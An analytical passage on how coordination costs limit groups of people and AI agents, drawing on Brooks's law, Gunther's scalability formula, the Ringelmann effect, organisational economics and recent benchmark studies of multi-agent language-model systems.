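Yudkowsky thought long chains might also explain the pattern Goetz described in the MegaEarth discussion, in which adding scientists does little to speed up science. He considered several other explanations, including a "hero theory" in which people stop aiming for important work once somebody else holds the important position. In the end he mostly blamed how people organise science. He took this as good news for a single AI that expands onto more hardware, but a group of AI agents could also benefit if it organised itself better than human scientists do.

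Long chains slow a collective down, but they don't make a problem permanently unsolvable. Problems that need many facts at once may be worse. Suppose two people each know some of a million possible facts and want to find out whether there is any fact they both know. Computer scientists have proved that in the worst case, the number of bits the two people must exchange grows in proportion to the number of possible facts, even if they accept a small chance of error. Speech carries about 40 bits a second, so sending a million bits would take about seven hours. If they only wanted to add up how many facts each of them knows, each could send a number of about 20 bits. How well a collective copes depends on whether each member's knowledge has a short summary that is enough for the problem.

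The economist and the physicist in Sotala and Valpola's example have a harder task, because they are looking for a resemblance between two theories instead of an exact match. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of fields. If an insight combines one idea from each of six fields, and each field has 100 candidates, there are 10¹² combinations. A group whose members could hold only one combination at a time would have to go through them, unless partial combinations gave it clues. A mind that held all 600 ideas might notice the connection without trying every combination, as people do when one memory reminds them of another, but there is no proof that it would.

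### Relays and very long proofs

Ought, a research organisation, studied whether people could solve hard problems in small pieces. In its relay programming experiments, each programmer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and then left notes and code for another programmer who hadn't seen the problem. In early trials, the programmers solved only a small share of the puzzles.

More programmers would not necessarily have solved the rest. Suppose a puzzle needs an hour of productive work and each programmer has a ten-minute shift. If each spends five minutes reading the notes, 12 programmers can finish it. If reading takes nine minutes, it takes 60. If reading takes all ten, no number of programmers can finish it. A relay of any size therefore fails when even the shortest explanation that would let the next person continue takes a whole shift or more to read.

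Scientists have decades rather than an artificially short ten-minute shift, but they would face the same limit in a field that took a whole career to learn. This limit may matter sooner for AI agents that can process only a limited amount of text at a time.

Collectives have done much better in mathematics. For example, about 100 authors proved the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. The proof runs to more than ten thousand pages in several hundred papers, and hardly anyone could have checked all of it alone. But in 1972 the mathematician Daniel Gorenstein set out a programme to organise the remaining work, so at least one person understood the whole in outline. He announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one part had a serious gap. Mathematicians relied on the theorem for about twenty years before Michael Aschbacher and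 Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, with about 1,200 more pages.

The work on gaps between prime numbers shows more directly what individuals and groups each contributed. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. An online collaboration called Polymath lowered the bound to 4,680 within months. James Maynard then found a different method by himself and lowered it to 600, and Polymath used his method to reach 246.

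Here individuals came up with the new ideas, and the group was very good at improving them. But three steps in one problem are not enough to establish a general rule. Zhang built on earlier work by a team of three, and Terence Tao, a leading member of Polymath, found Maynard's main idea independently. Both cases also involve proofs, which members can check in pieces, so they are weak evidence about problems where nobody can judge a piece without understanding the whole.

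### Several voices in one record

The difference between one mind and a group is less obvious in reasoning models, AI systems that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) suggest that these models do better because their chains of thought resemble a discussion between people with different views.

Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, answered 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other areas, as did ordinary models, including close relatives of each. Another AI model counted four features of conversation in the text: questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and attempts to reconcile them. At equal text length, the share of responses containing questions followed by answers was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1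 than for its ordinary relative. The difference was 21 points for shifts of perspective and 19 for reconciliation. All of these features were more common on harder problems.

These are correlations, so Kim and colleagues also changed a model's internal activity while it worked. In a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, they found a pattern of activity associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They tested the model on 1,024 puzzles from Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

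Kim and colleagues got the doubling by strengthening one pattern they had picked out, the surprise pattern. When they strengthened randomly chosen conversational patterns instead, accuracy rose only about four percentage points more than with random patterns unrelated to conversation. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results much more often, so the benefit might come partly from a habit of stopping to check, which people often express in conversational words. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, most of the effect comes through routes other than checking and similar habits, but this result depends on how well they measured those habits.

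They also trained small models by rewarding correct answers in the right format. One model's accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and questions and conflicting perspectives became more common, although the training did not reward them directly. In another test, they first trained models on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems correctly. After 40 steps of reward training, one model reached about 38 per cent with dialogues and 28 per cent with monologues. For a second model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. But the first of these two models eventually caught up without any dialogue training, so the dialogues may mainly have helped it learn faster.

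Evans and colleagues say that the conversational structure causally accounts for the accuracy of reasoning models. The claim is stronger than the experiments justify, even though Evans and Agüera y Arcas worked on both papers. The direct manipulation covered only one small model and one number game.

Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion. By the shared-state definition of coupling, it is much closer to an integrated mind. The same model writes all the voices in a single record, with access to everything written so far. No voice has private knowledge or can keep working while the others speak.

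The study therefore supports the collective view's claim that different perspectives and open disagreement help with hard problems, but counts against its claim that this requires separate members. *Superintelligence 5* assumed that one fast system could try different approaches in turn, and a single model seems to do so to some extent. But all the voices come from the same training. Their disagreement can lead the model to recheck a careless step, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, whereas a colleague with a different background could.

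### Three judges and an inconsistent court

A contradiction is fairly easy to notice in a single record, but a group that votes can contradict itself even when every member is consistent. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages, which requires that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Owes damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
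| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the rule correctly. Yet the court finds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant owes nothing. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule can meet four reasonable demands at once. Such a rule would have to accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, treat all members equally, decide every question in the same way from the members' views on that question, and always produce complete and consistent group judgments.

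Their remedy is to stop requiring the group to settle each question separately. The court could vote on the two premises and derive the conclusion from them, which would lead it to award damages even though two of the three judges think it shouldn't. Alternatively, it could vote provisionally on everything, look for contradictions, and decide which judgment to give up. In either case, something has to compare the group's judgments with one another, so the remedy makes the group slightly more like an integrated mind.

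Voting on the premises can also make the group more accurate. Suppose both premises are true and each judge is independently right about each one 70 per cent of the time. Each judge then accepts both premises, and so reaches the right conclusion, only 49 per cent of the time. If 101 judges vote on the conclusion, the majority is right about 42 per cent of the time. If they vote on the premises, the court is right almost every time. The court can therefore reliably reach the correct conclusion even when most of its judges reject it.

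With only three judges, the gain is smaller, from 49 to 61 per cent. If only one premise is true, voting on the conclusion does slightly better than voting on the premises, at 89 per cent against 83, because a judge can reject the claim for the wrong reason and still be right. Voting on the premises also requires someone to know what they are and how they fit together. For a problem that no member understands, dividing it into premises may be the hardest part.

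### Groups of AI agents as a path to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues use List and Pettit's work to describe one of four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI agents could form "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, with beliefs and aims distinct from those of their members. Someone might design such a group, or it might grow out of a market in which agents buy and sell services.

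They expect AI groups to communicate faster than human organisations. A chief executive can talk to only a few people, so a large firm needs many layers of managers. An AI in the same position could communicate with every employee directly. They suggest that a group's abilities might grow in proportion to its size or even faster, but stress that the behaviour of such complex systems is poorly understood.

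The report also claims that groups could go far beyond human level even if individual systems got stuck near it because they couldn't form new concepts. Deutsch's opponents would reject this claim, because adding members doesn't supply an ability that every member lacks. The members could still divide work, search longer and combine known concepts, which may be enough to solve many problems that today's experts can't.

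The difficulty is greatest when the members are copies. Genewein and colleagues write that human groups gain from working in parallel and from differences between specialists. Copies can clearly work in parallel. But specialisation in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial, they note, because developers mostly give the same general model different instructions, and the gains often come from parallel work. They leave open how far such a group can exceed the sum of its members' separate efforts.

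However, an operator could train some copies on different experience, so that one learned economics in depth and another physics. The copies would then have something to tell each other, but like a human economist and physicist, they would face the problem of knowing what was worth telling.

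## How coordination costs grow with the size of a group

Even when the members of a collective know what to tell one another, telling it takes time away from the work. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each person can talk to *n* − 1 others and multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice. Ten people form 45 pairs and 50 people form 1,225, so the group that is five times as large has about 27 times as many possible one-to-one conversations.

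Suppose everyone in a group works 40 hours a week and has to spend half an hour of that talking with each other member. In a group of ten, each person spends 4.5 hours talking. In a group of 50 it is 24.5 hours, and in a group of 81 it is the whole week. The group gets the most done with about 40 people, who have a total of 820 hours left for work, about as many as 20 people who never had to talk.

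The computer scientist Frederick Brooks made this problem famous in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, and when the project fell behind, he added programmers. He later concluded that they had delayed it further. His generalisation that adding people to a late software project makes it later is now known as Brooks's law. He blamed both the extra conversations and the time that existing staff spend teaching newcomers.

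For example, suppose ten programmers have four weeks of work left and their manager adds five more. Each newcomer needs three weeks of training, which takes up half of one experienced programmer's time. The project has the equivalent of 7.5 productive people during the training and 15 afterwards, so it finishes after about 4.2 weeks, slightly later than it would have without the newcomers. If the ten had had eight weeks of work left, adding five people would have shortened the project by more than a week. Brooks called his own law an "outrageous oversimplification".

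Groups also avoid most of the possible conversations by dividing into teams. If 50 people form five teams of ten and only one person from each team talks to the other teams, 235 pairs need to talk instead of 1,225. This is Simon's idea of strong links within units and weak links between them. But a message between ordinary members of two teams has to pass through two other people, who may not see why it matters.

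### Queueing and consistency

A formula from computer engineering separates two ways in which a group can slow itself down. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, gives the output of *N* processors, relative to the output of one, as

output = *N* / (1 + *a*(*N* − 1) + *bN*(*N* − 1))

Here *a* stands for work that has to wait for something the members share, and *b* for the work needed to keep the members consistent with one another. Gunther derives the formula from machines that break down and wait for one repairman, but it also fits programmers who share one reviewer.

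Suppose each programmer works alone for 19 hours on a piece of code and then needs an hour of the reviewer's time. One programmer finishes a piece every 20 hours, and the review takes a twentieth of that time, so *a* is 0.05. If 100 programmers all submit their code at once, the reviewer needs 100 hours, so the round takes 119 hours. One programmer would have finished about six pieces in that time, so 100 programmers produce only about 17 times as much as one. The reviewer can't approve more than one piece an hour, however many programmers join, so the group can't produce more than 20 times what one programmer does. In general, if *b* is zero, a group's output can't exceed 1/*a* times that of one member. Computer scientists call this special case Amdahl's law.

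Now suppose the reviewer also has to check each piece for conflicts with every other piece in the round, and each check takes 72 seconds. This makes *b* 0.001. With 100 programmers, each piece needs 99 checks and a round takes 317 hours instead of 119. The checks grow with the square of the group, so at some point an extra member adds more checking than work. Output is highest when *N* is √((1 − *a*)/*b*), which is about 31 here:

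| Members | Queueing only (*a* = 0.05) | Consistency only (*b* = 0.001) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 16.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

When queueing and consistency both slow the group, a hundred members achieve slightly less than ten, and a thousand achieve less than one member working alone. Queueing alone makes extra members useless, but they reduce the group's output only when the consistency term is included.

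The size of each cost depends on the task. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (Holtman and Gunther, 2008) lists searching text in parallel as a task with neither cost, because no searcher has to wait for another or know what another has found. Tasks that must happen in a fixed sequence have the queueing cost. Gunther classifies updating shared database records as the worst case, with both costs. A hundred people editing one plan would face similar costs.

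The formula also describes a worst case, because it assumes that all the programmers join the queue at once. If they submitted their code at different times, a smaller group could get close to 20 times one person's output, though no group could exceed that limit. The time spent on checks grows with the square of the group's size because one reviewer does them all. If pairs of programmers compared their pieces in parallel, each programmer would make only *N* − 1 comparisons per piece, and output would level off instead of falling.

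A larger group can also take on a larger job. If the part that has to queue stays the same size and only the divisible part grows with the group, 100 members with an *a* of 0.05 could do about 95 times as much as one member in the same time. This result, known as Gustafson's law, applies to a group reading an archive with 100 times as many documents, but not to a group trying to finish a fixed job sooner. Gunther notes that such nearly proportional growth has been hard to achieve in practice.

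Engineers usually find *a* and *b* by fitting the formula to measurements, so the formula describes a slowdown more than it explains one. Gunther compares the consistency term to Brooks's law, but only as an analogy, and he offers no measurements of people. For a collective of millions, the range that matters is above the system's best size. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), which extends the approach to robotics, criticizes how few researchers other than Gunther have studied that range.

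### Pulling on a rope

Ivan Steiner defined process loss as the gap between what a group could produce, given its members' abilities, and what it does produce. Psychologists have measured this loss in human groups. It is easiest to measure when members' contributions simply add up, as when they all pull on one rope.

In the 1880s, the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled alone and in groups. His original article, published in 1913, was mainly about the best ways to push or pull a load. Psychologists relied on a short German summary from 1927 until Kravitz and Martin (1986) tracked down the original for *Ringelmann rediscovered*. According to that summary, one person pulled with an average force of 63 kilograms, three people with 160 and eight with 248. The group of three therefore managed 85 per cent of the sum of its members' separate pulls,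 and the group of eight only 49 per cent.

Steiner noticed that the losses grew with the number of pairs. Two people lost 0.14 times one person's pull, three lost 0.45 times and eight lost about 4.1 times, or roughly 0.15 per pair in each group. This resembles Brooks's count, but the pattern can't continue for long, since it implies that 15 people would exert no force.

Ringelmann blamed poor coordination, although he knew that people might also try less hard. Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, tried to separate these causes. They first repeated the experiment with 102 male students in groups of six, using a frame with footrests to prevent slipping. Pairs pulled at 91 per cent of their members' combined solo strength, groups of three at 82 per cent and groups of six at 78 per cent. The losses for pairs and groups of three were slightly larger than Ringelmann's,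 but the percentage lost barely grew after the third person.

They then blindfolded 36 other students, who believed that up to five people were pulling behind them. Those people were assistants who grunted as if pulling and made the rope sway, but didn't pull. Students who thought they were in a group of six pulled at 86 per cent of their solo strength, although they had nobody to coordinate with. So about 14 of the 22 percentage points lost in real groups of six seem to come from reduced effort. This comparison is approximate because the two experiments used different people and slightly different procedures.

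Latane, Williams and Harkins pointed out another weakness in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979). When fewer people pulled, more stood and watched, so the students may have tried harder alone because they had a larger audience. Latane and colleagues kept the audience the same and asked students to shout as loudly as they could. The students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of shouting, so they could not tell whether anyone else was shouting. When they believed five others were shouting, they produced 74 per cent as much sound pressure as when they believed they were alone. In real groups of six, each person produced only 36 per cent as much. Latane and colleagues concluded that reduced effort and poor coordination each caused about half the loss.

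The coordination half of that result is misleading as evidence about organisations. Sound waves from separate voices partly cancel out, so the combined sound pressure of equally loud people grows with the square root of their number. Six people shouting with full effort would therefore produce about 2.4 times the pressure of one, or 41 per cent of a solo shout per person, however well they worked together. The effort half doesn't have this problem, because it compares shouts by the same person under different beliefs.

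Reduced effort in groups, which psychologists call social loafing, is well established. *Social loafing a meta-analytic review and theoretical integration* (Karau and Williams, 1993) combined 78 studies and found the effect across many tasks and populations, though its size depended on many conditions. One explanation is that group members share the credit, so each receives only 1/*n* of the reward for trying harder. Copies of an AI model need not respond to credit this way, and an operator can log what each one does. But the copies would still have to coordinate to avoid working against each other.

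Larger groups don't always do worse per member. *Superefficient teamwork in weaver ants* reports that weaver ants almost doubled their average force per ant as their teams grew, whereas ants in an older study that Ingham and colleagues cite pulled prey at 77 per cent of their individual strength in groups of three or four. Some weaver ants pull while others hold on behind them in chains, and the ants behind grip well enough with their feet to keep the force from being lost. The ants gain because they do different jobs, which neither Gunther's formula nor the rope experiments allow for.

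### How far should people specialise?

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled the balance between specialisation and coordination in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992). In their model, a product requires many tasks, and a shortfall in any one of them limits the whole output. A team divides the tasks equally, so each person in a larger team has fewer tasks and can spend more time learning and performing each one. Output per person therefore rises with the size of the team. Coordination costs per person also rise, because larger teams have more misunderstandings, conflicts of interest and opportunities to shirk.

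Suppose that each person in a team of *n* people produces √*n* units of output and loses 0.1*n* units to coordination. In a team of 25, each person produces 5 units and loses 2.5, which leaves 2.5, the highest net output per person at any team size. In a team of 100, coordination uses up all the output. If the coordination loss is halved at every size, the best size rises to 100 people and the net output per person doubles to 5. More efficient coordination therefore reduces the loss at any given size and also allows people to specialise further.

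Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits specialisation, since a village can't keep a full-time nail-maker busy. Becker and Murphy thought coordination costs were usually the tighter limit. A large city, for example, has many paediatricians with much the same skills, although it has enough patients for them to specialise much more narrowly. Their model also implies that teams should grow as general knowledge grows, because knowledge makes specialists more productive, which justifies higher coordination costs.

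Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains how a group can use rare knowledge without teaching it to everyone. Workers in his model face problems, some much more common than others. Learning to solve each kind of problem takes a lot of effort. A worker who can't solve a problem can pass it to someone else, but listening to the question takes that person's time whether or not they know the answer.

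A group is most efficient when its workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to experts. Suppose 100 workers each meet ten problems a week and can solve nine of them. The other 100 problems go to experts, who spend an hour on each, so the group needs two and a half full-time experts. If they solve 80, the last 20 take half of one top specialist's week. Only three or four people therefore need the rare knowledge. If it takes a year to learn, the group saves nearly 100 person-years of training compared with teaching it to every worker.

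This hierarchy works because someone facing a rare problem only needs to know that they can't solve it. Every unsolved problem goes to the same place, so they don't need to find the colleague who can solve it. In a real firm, people often have to search for the right person to ask, which takes time. Garicano's model also doesn't cover the economist and the physicist in Sotala and Valpola's example, because neither knew there was a question to ask.

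If communication were faster, so that experts needed six minutes per problem instead of an hour, one expert could serve 400 workers instead of 40. It would then make sense to teach the workers less and let them refer more problems. Faster communication therefore lets each expert serve more workers but makes the workers more dependent on the experts. Easier learning makes them less dependent, since workers who know more refer fewer problems.

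### Large and small research teams

If coordination is expensive, small teams should have an advantage in some kinds of work. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans looked for one in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), which covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. (Evans later co-wrote the 2026 paper that expects the next intelligence explosion to come from groups.)

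They measured whether a piece of work replaced what came before it or built on it. For a given paper, let *i* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only its references. The disruption index is

(*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

The disruption index of a paper is close to 1 if later researchers cite it without citing the earlier papers it cites, and close to −1 if they nearly always cite them together. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both it and its predecessors, and 20 cite only the predecessors, the paper scores 0.4.

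Larger teams had lower disruption scores on average for papers, patents and software. The pattern largely held when Wu and colleagues compared the same people in teams of different sizes, so a preference for small teams among unusual thinkers doesn't fully explain it. Large teams also tended to build on recent, popular work, while small teams drew on older work and often waited longer for recognition.

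Important work can have a low score. A 1995 experiment cooled sodium to just above absolute zero and produced a state of matter called a Bose–Einstein condensate. The experiment helped to win a Nobel Prize, but its score is well below zero because later papers cite it together with earlier work. Some experiments of this kind would have been very hard for small teams to do.

The more serious criticism is that the index depends on how many references a paper lists. Suppose the paper that scored 0.4 had listed more references, some of them famous. Twenty of the 60 later papers that cited it alone might now also cite something on its list, and another 80 papers might cite only its references. The numbers become 40, 40 and 100, and the score falls to 0, although the paper's ideas are unchanged. Both reference lists and teams have grown over the decades. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argued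 in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025) that this biases the index, and in their own analysis the link between larger teams and lower disruption was very small.

Even if the pattern is real, coordination may not cause it. Researchers choose a team's size to suit the problem, and developing a known idea may need more people than proposing a new one. The same people may also take bigger risks on a small project with little money invested in it. The study is therefore weak evidence that splitting a large team would make its members more original.

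### Would faster communication remove the need for hierarchy?

Genewein and colleagues expect AI groups to need fewer layers of managers than human firms because AIs can communicate faster. One central agent could gather information, plan and decide for a large group directly. If the agents were copies of one system, they could also share goals, which would remove much of the conflict and shirking that Becker and Murphy counted as coordination costs.

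A firm with 10,000 workers needs 1,111 managers in four layers if each manager can supervise ten people, but only 101 in two layers if each can supervise 100. If every worker wrote a 1,000-word report each day, a chief reading 250 words a minute would need 667 hours to read one day's reports. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can take in several books in seconds. At three 100,000-word books every ten seconds, a model would need about six minutes.

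The chief must also make decisions about the reports. If each report needs a one-minute decision that depends on the previous ones, the chief needs seven days of uninterrupted thought to get through one day's reports. A single centre removes most conversations between members but makes them all wait for the same person. In Gunther's terms, flattening the hierarchy can lower *b* and raise *a*.

More bandwidth lowers *a* only to the extent that members are queueing to transfer information. In the programmers example, suppose the reviewer spends 50 minutes of each hour reading the code and 10 judging it. If reading were instant, the ceiling on the group's output would rise from 20 times one member's to 115 times. If the reviewer instead spends 10 minutes reading and 50 judging, the ceiling would rise only to about 24 times. More bandwidth also doesn't shorten steps that have to happen in order,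 or a physical test that everyone is waiting for.

The effect on *b* could be larger, since much of the cost of consistency is telling everyone what has changed. But a lower *b* alone gives a limited benefit:

| *a* | *b* | Best number of members | Output relative to one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 31 | 9.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | 97 | 14.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.00001 | 308 | 17.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.0001 | 100 | 40.2 |

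Even if the overhead of keeping members consistent fell a hundredfold, output would only about double, because the queue would still limit it to 20 times one member's. Cutting both the queueing and consistency overhead tenfold would increase output much more. These values of *a* and *b* are illustrative, and researchers have only begun to measure such overhead in teams of AI agents.

Some of *b* would also remain even if the agents could transmit unlimited data. When one agent changes a shared design, the others have to work out whether the change affects them and redo anything that relied on the old version. More bandwidth wouldn't reduce this work or make signals travel faster. In an Earth-sized group, a request to the centre and its reply would still take at least 42 milliseconds, and in that time very fast agents could do a lot of work on outdated assumptions.

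An operator could shorten the queue by running many copies of the central agent. That would work well for decisions that don't affect one another. If the decisions do affect one another, the copies have to stay consistent, and part of the cost moves from *a* back to *b*.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that, with a fixed budget, enlarging a group eventually makes coordination increasingly difficult. They also warn that moving data between chips can take up most of a large system's time. The machines that run the agents therefore have the same problem, and high bandwidth brings its own overhead.

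Garicano's model suggests that copying agents could remove more layers of hierarchy than increasing bandwidth could. In the model, hierarchy exists because each person has to learn rare knowledge separately. If an operator can train one agent and copy it, every worker can have the expert's knowledge and will need to pass far fewer problems up. Layers could still make sense if systems with more knowledge cost more to run. Cheap agents would then handle the common problems and pass the rest to an expensive one, much as in a human firm.

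## Controlled experiments with groups of AI agents

Groups of AI agents let researchers measure coordination costs directly, because an experimenter can run the same model alone and in a group on the same task. For a fair comparison, the single agent and the group need the same tools, instructions and total computation. Researchers usually count computation in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Suppose one agent solves 40 per cent of a set of tasks and a group of five solves 50 per cent. If the group used five times as much computation, the single agent might also have reached 50 per cent with that amount, by checking its answers or trying again. Unequal computation matters less when a group with more of it does worse, because the extra computation is unlikely to explain the lower score.

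Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, aimed to make a fair, large-scale comparison. They tested 260 configurations, each with one model in one arrangement on one set of tasks. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were current in 2025.

They compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In the independent arrangement, three agents worked without contact, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator divided the task among three other agents, checked their results and combined them. In peer debate, three agents discussed the task over three rounds. The hybrid arrangement had an orchestrator and also let the other agents talk to one another.

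The tasks came from six benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. The changes in this table are relative to one agent's score, so +80.8% in finance means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent:

| Task | One agent's score | Independent agents | Agents with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
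| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Peer debate did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%) but did much worse on crafting (−41.5%). The average change across all groups and tasks was −0.3%.

### Why groups failed at crafting

In the crafting tasks, an agent has to make an object from materials it already holds. To make a wall of diorite, a kind of rock, a single agent took three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a group with an orchestrator, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third crafted the wall. Only the third agent's job was necessary, because looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory. The group spent the rest of its effort on messages.

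Financial analysis is much easier to divide among agents. A single agent searched the news, then company filings, then other sources, and examined none of them in depth. In a group with an orchestrator, one agent studied news and regulation, another read the filings and a third assessed the company's operations. None of the three had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

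Even so, coordination explains only part of the finance result. Independent agents, whose answers nobody compared, did 57 per cent better than a single agent. That is about 70 per cent of the gain that groups with an orchestrator made.

### Were the budgets equal?

Kim and colleagues explain the losses by the way groups use up a fixed budget. They counted turns, in each of which an agent reasons and responds, and estimated from records of the runs how much each arrangement amplified errors:

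| Arrangement | Turns per task | Extra turns | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | none | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Peer debate | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

Not all of the extra turns are messages, since independent agents exchange none. Kim and colleagues say that every arrangement had the same average budget of 4,800 tokens per task, so a single agent could use about 670 tokens on each turn and a hybrid group only about 110.

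However, some of their other figures suggest that the budgets weren't equal. They rate a single agent as about five times as successful per token as a hybrid group, but the two had similar success rates of 47 and 45 per cent, so the hybrid groups must have used nearly five times as many tokens. The settings they list also allow one agent 10 steps, three debating agents 27, and three agents under an orchestrator 45.

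If the groups did have more computation, their losses at crafting are stronger evidence against them, but a shortage of tokens is a less convincing explanation for those losses. Part of their gain in finance might also come simply from doing more searches.

### Do groups multiply errors?

Independent groups failed on 63 per cent of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, which failed on about 53 per cent. Across arrangements, Kim and colleagues put this task-level amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3. The amplification of 17.2 for independent agents cannot be a ratio of task failure rates, since even a group that failed every task would fail less than twice as often as a single agent.

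The larger figure is supposed to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. It is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' other results for independent groups, which took only 1.6 times as many turns in total and had no recorded coordination failures. After they accounted for other factors, the figure helped predict an arrangement's score only in combination with the single agent's score.

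The evidence that checking helps is better. Groups with an orchestrator solved 46 per cent of tasks, while independent groups solved 37 per cent. An orchestrator also cut the rate at which agents overlooked something they had already established to about 8 per cent, from 16 to 25 per cent. In hybrid groups, agents misread messages or got in each other's way in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent under an orchestrator alone.

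But the independent groups were an unusually weak comparison because nobody took a vote among their answers. Some of the other groups' advantage may come from having any sensible way to combine answers.

### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues also concluded that adding agents stops helping once a single agent can solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. A group has less room to improve on a strong agent, but it still has the overhead of coordination.

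The number comes from an equation that they fitted to all 260 configurations. In it, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*P*

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit is zero when *P* is 0.17, which they convert to a score of about 45 per cent.

This threshold is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number were exact, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to nearly 0.7 above it. The evidence for the second number also weakens if we account for all the data coming from only six benchmarks. The chance of seeing such a strong effect by luck then rises from 0.4 to 10.5 per cent.

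Kim and colleagues call the loss of benefit their most robust finding because a related result survives this stricter test. That result is that configurations score higher where a single agent scores higher, which doesn't show when a group stops helping. Arrangements with high error amplification did worse where single agents were strong, and this result, which also survives the test, supports their finding more directly.

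The averages don't follow the threshold closely either. Debating agents did better than a single agent on office tasks, even though the single agent already scored 63 per cent. Groups with an orchestrator did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where the single agent scored 34 per cent. For individual models, the rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 results on the software and command-line benchmarks. But each of those results is based on only 20 tasks, so a typical score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

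The whole equation explains about 37 per cent of the variation in configurations it wasn't fitted to (a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 per cent, so the detailed measures of coordination add almost nothing to the predictions.

The equation does better at ranking arrangements, and it picked the best one in 87 per cent of held-out cases on familiar benchmarks. Kim and colleagues then tried it on three newer models doing web research:

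| Model | One agent | Best group | Hybrid group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% |

The equation predicted that the hybrid group would be best for all three models, and it was wrong each time. The pattern fits the idea that weaker agents gain more from working in a group. But none of the three models scored above 45 per cent alone, so this test can't show whether groups of newer models lose their advantage once a single agent scores higher than that.

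The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The conclusion in its title depends on the tasks staying the same. As models improve, a single agent will score above 45 per cent on more of the existing benchmarks, but people will also give agents harder tasks on which they start well below that score.

### How many independent agents is a team worth?

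Kim and colleagues measured results on long tasks. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used short questions to find out how much separate information each extra agent adds. They started from the formula for the effective number of members, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*), and allowed the correlation *r* to fall as the team grows:

*r* = *c*/*N*ᵝ

If β is 0, the correlation stays at *c* however many agents join, and the effective number of independent agents never exceeds 1/*c*. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but ever more slowly. If β is 1 or more, it eventually grows in proportion to the team's size.

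The main experiments used up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to answer hard multiple-choice questions and 1,017 maths problems. Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, agents saw all the others' answers. In the self-correction condition, each saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, they saw irrelevant answers to other questions.

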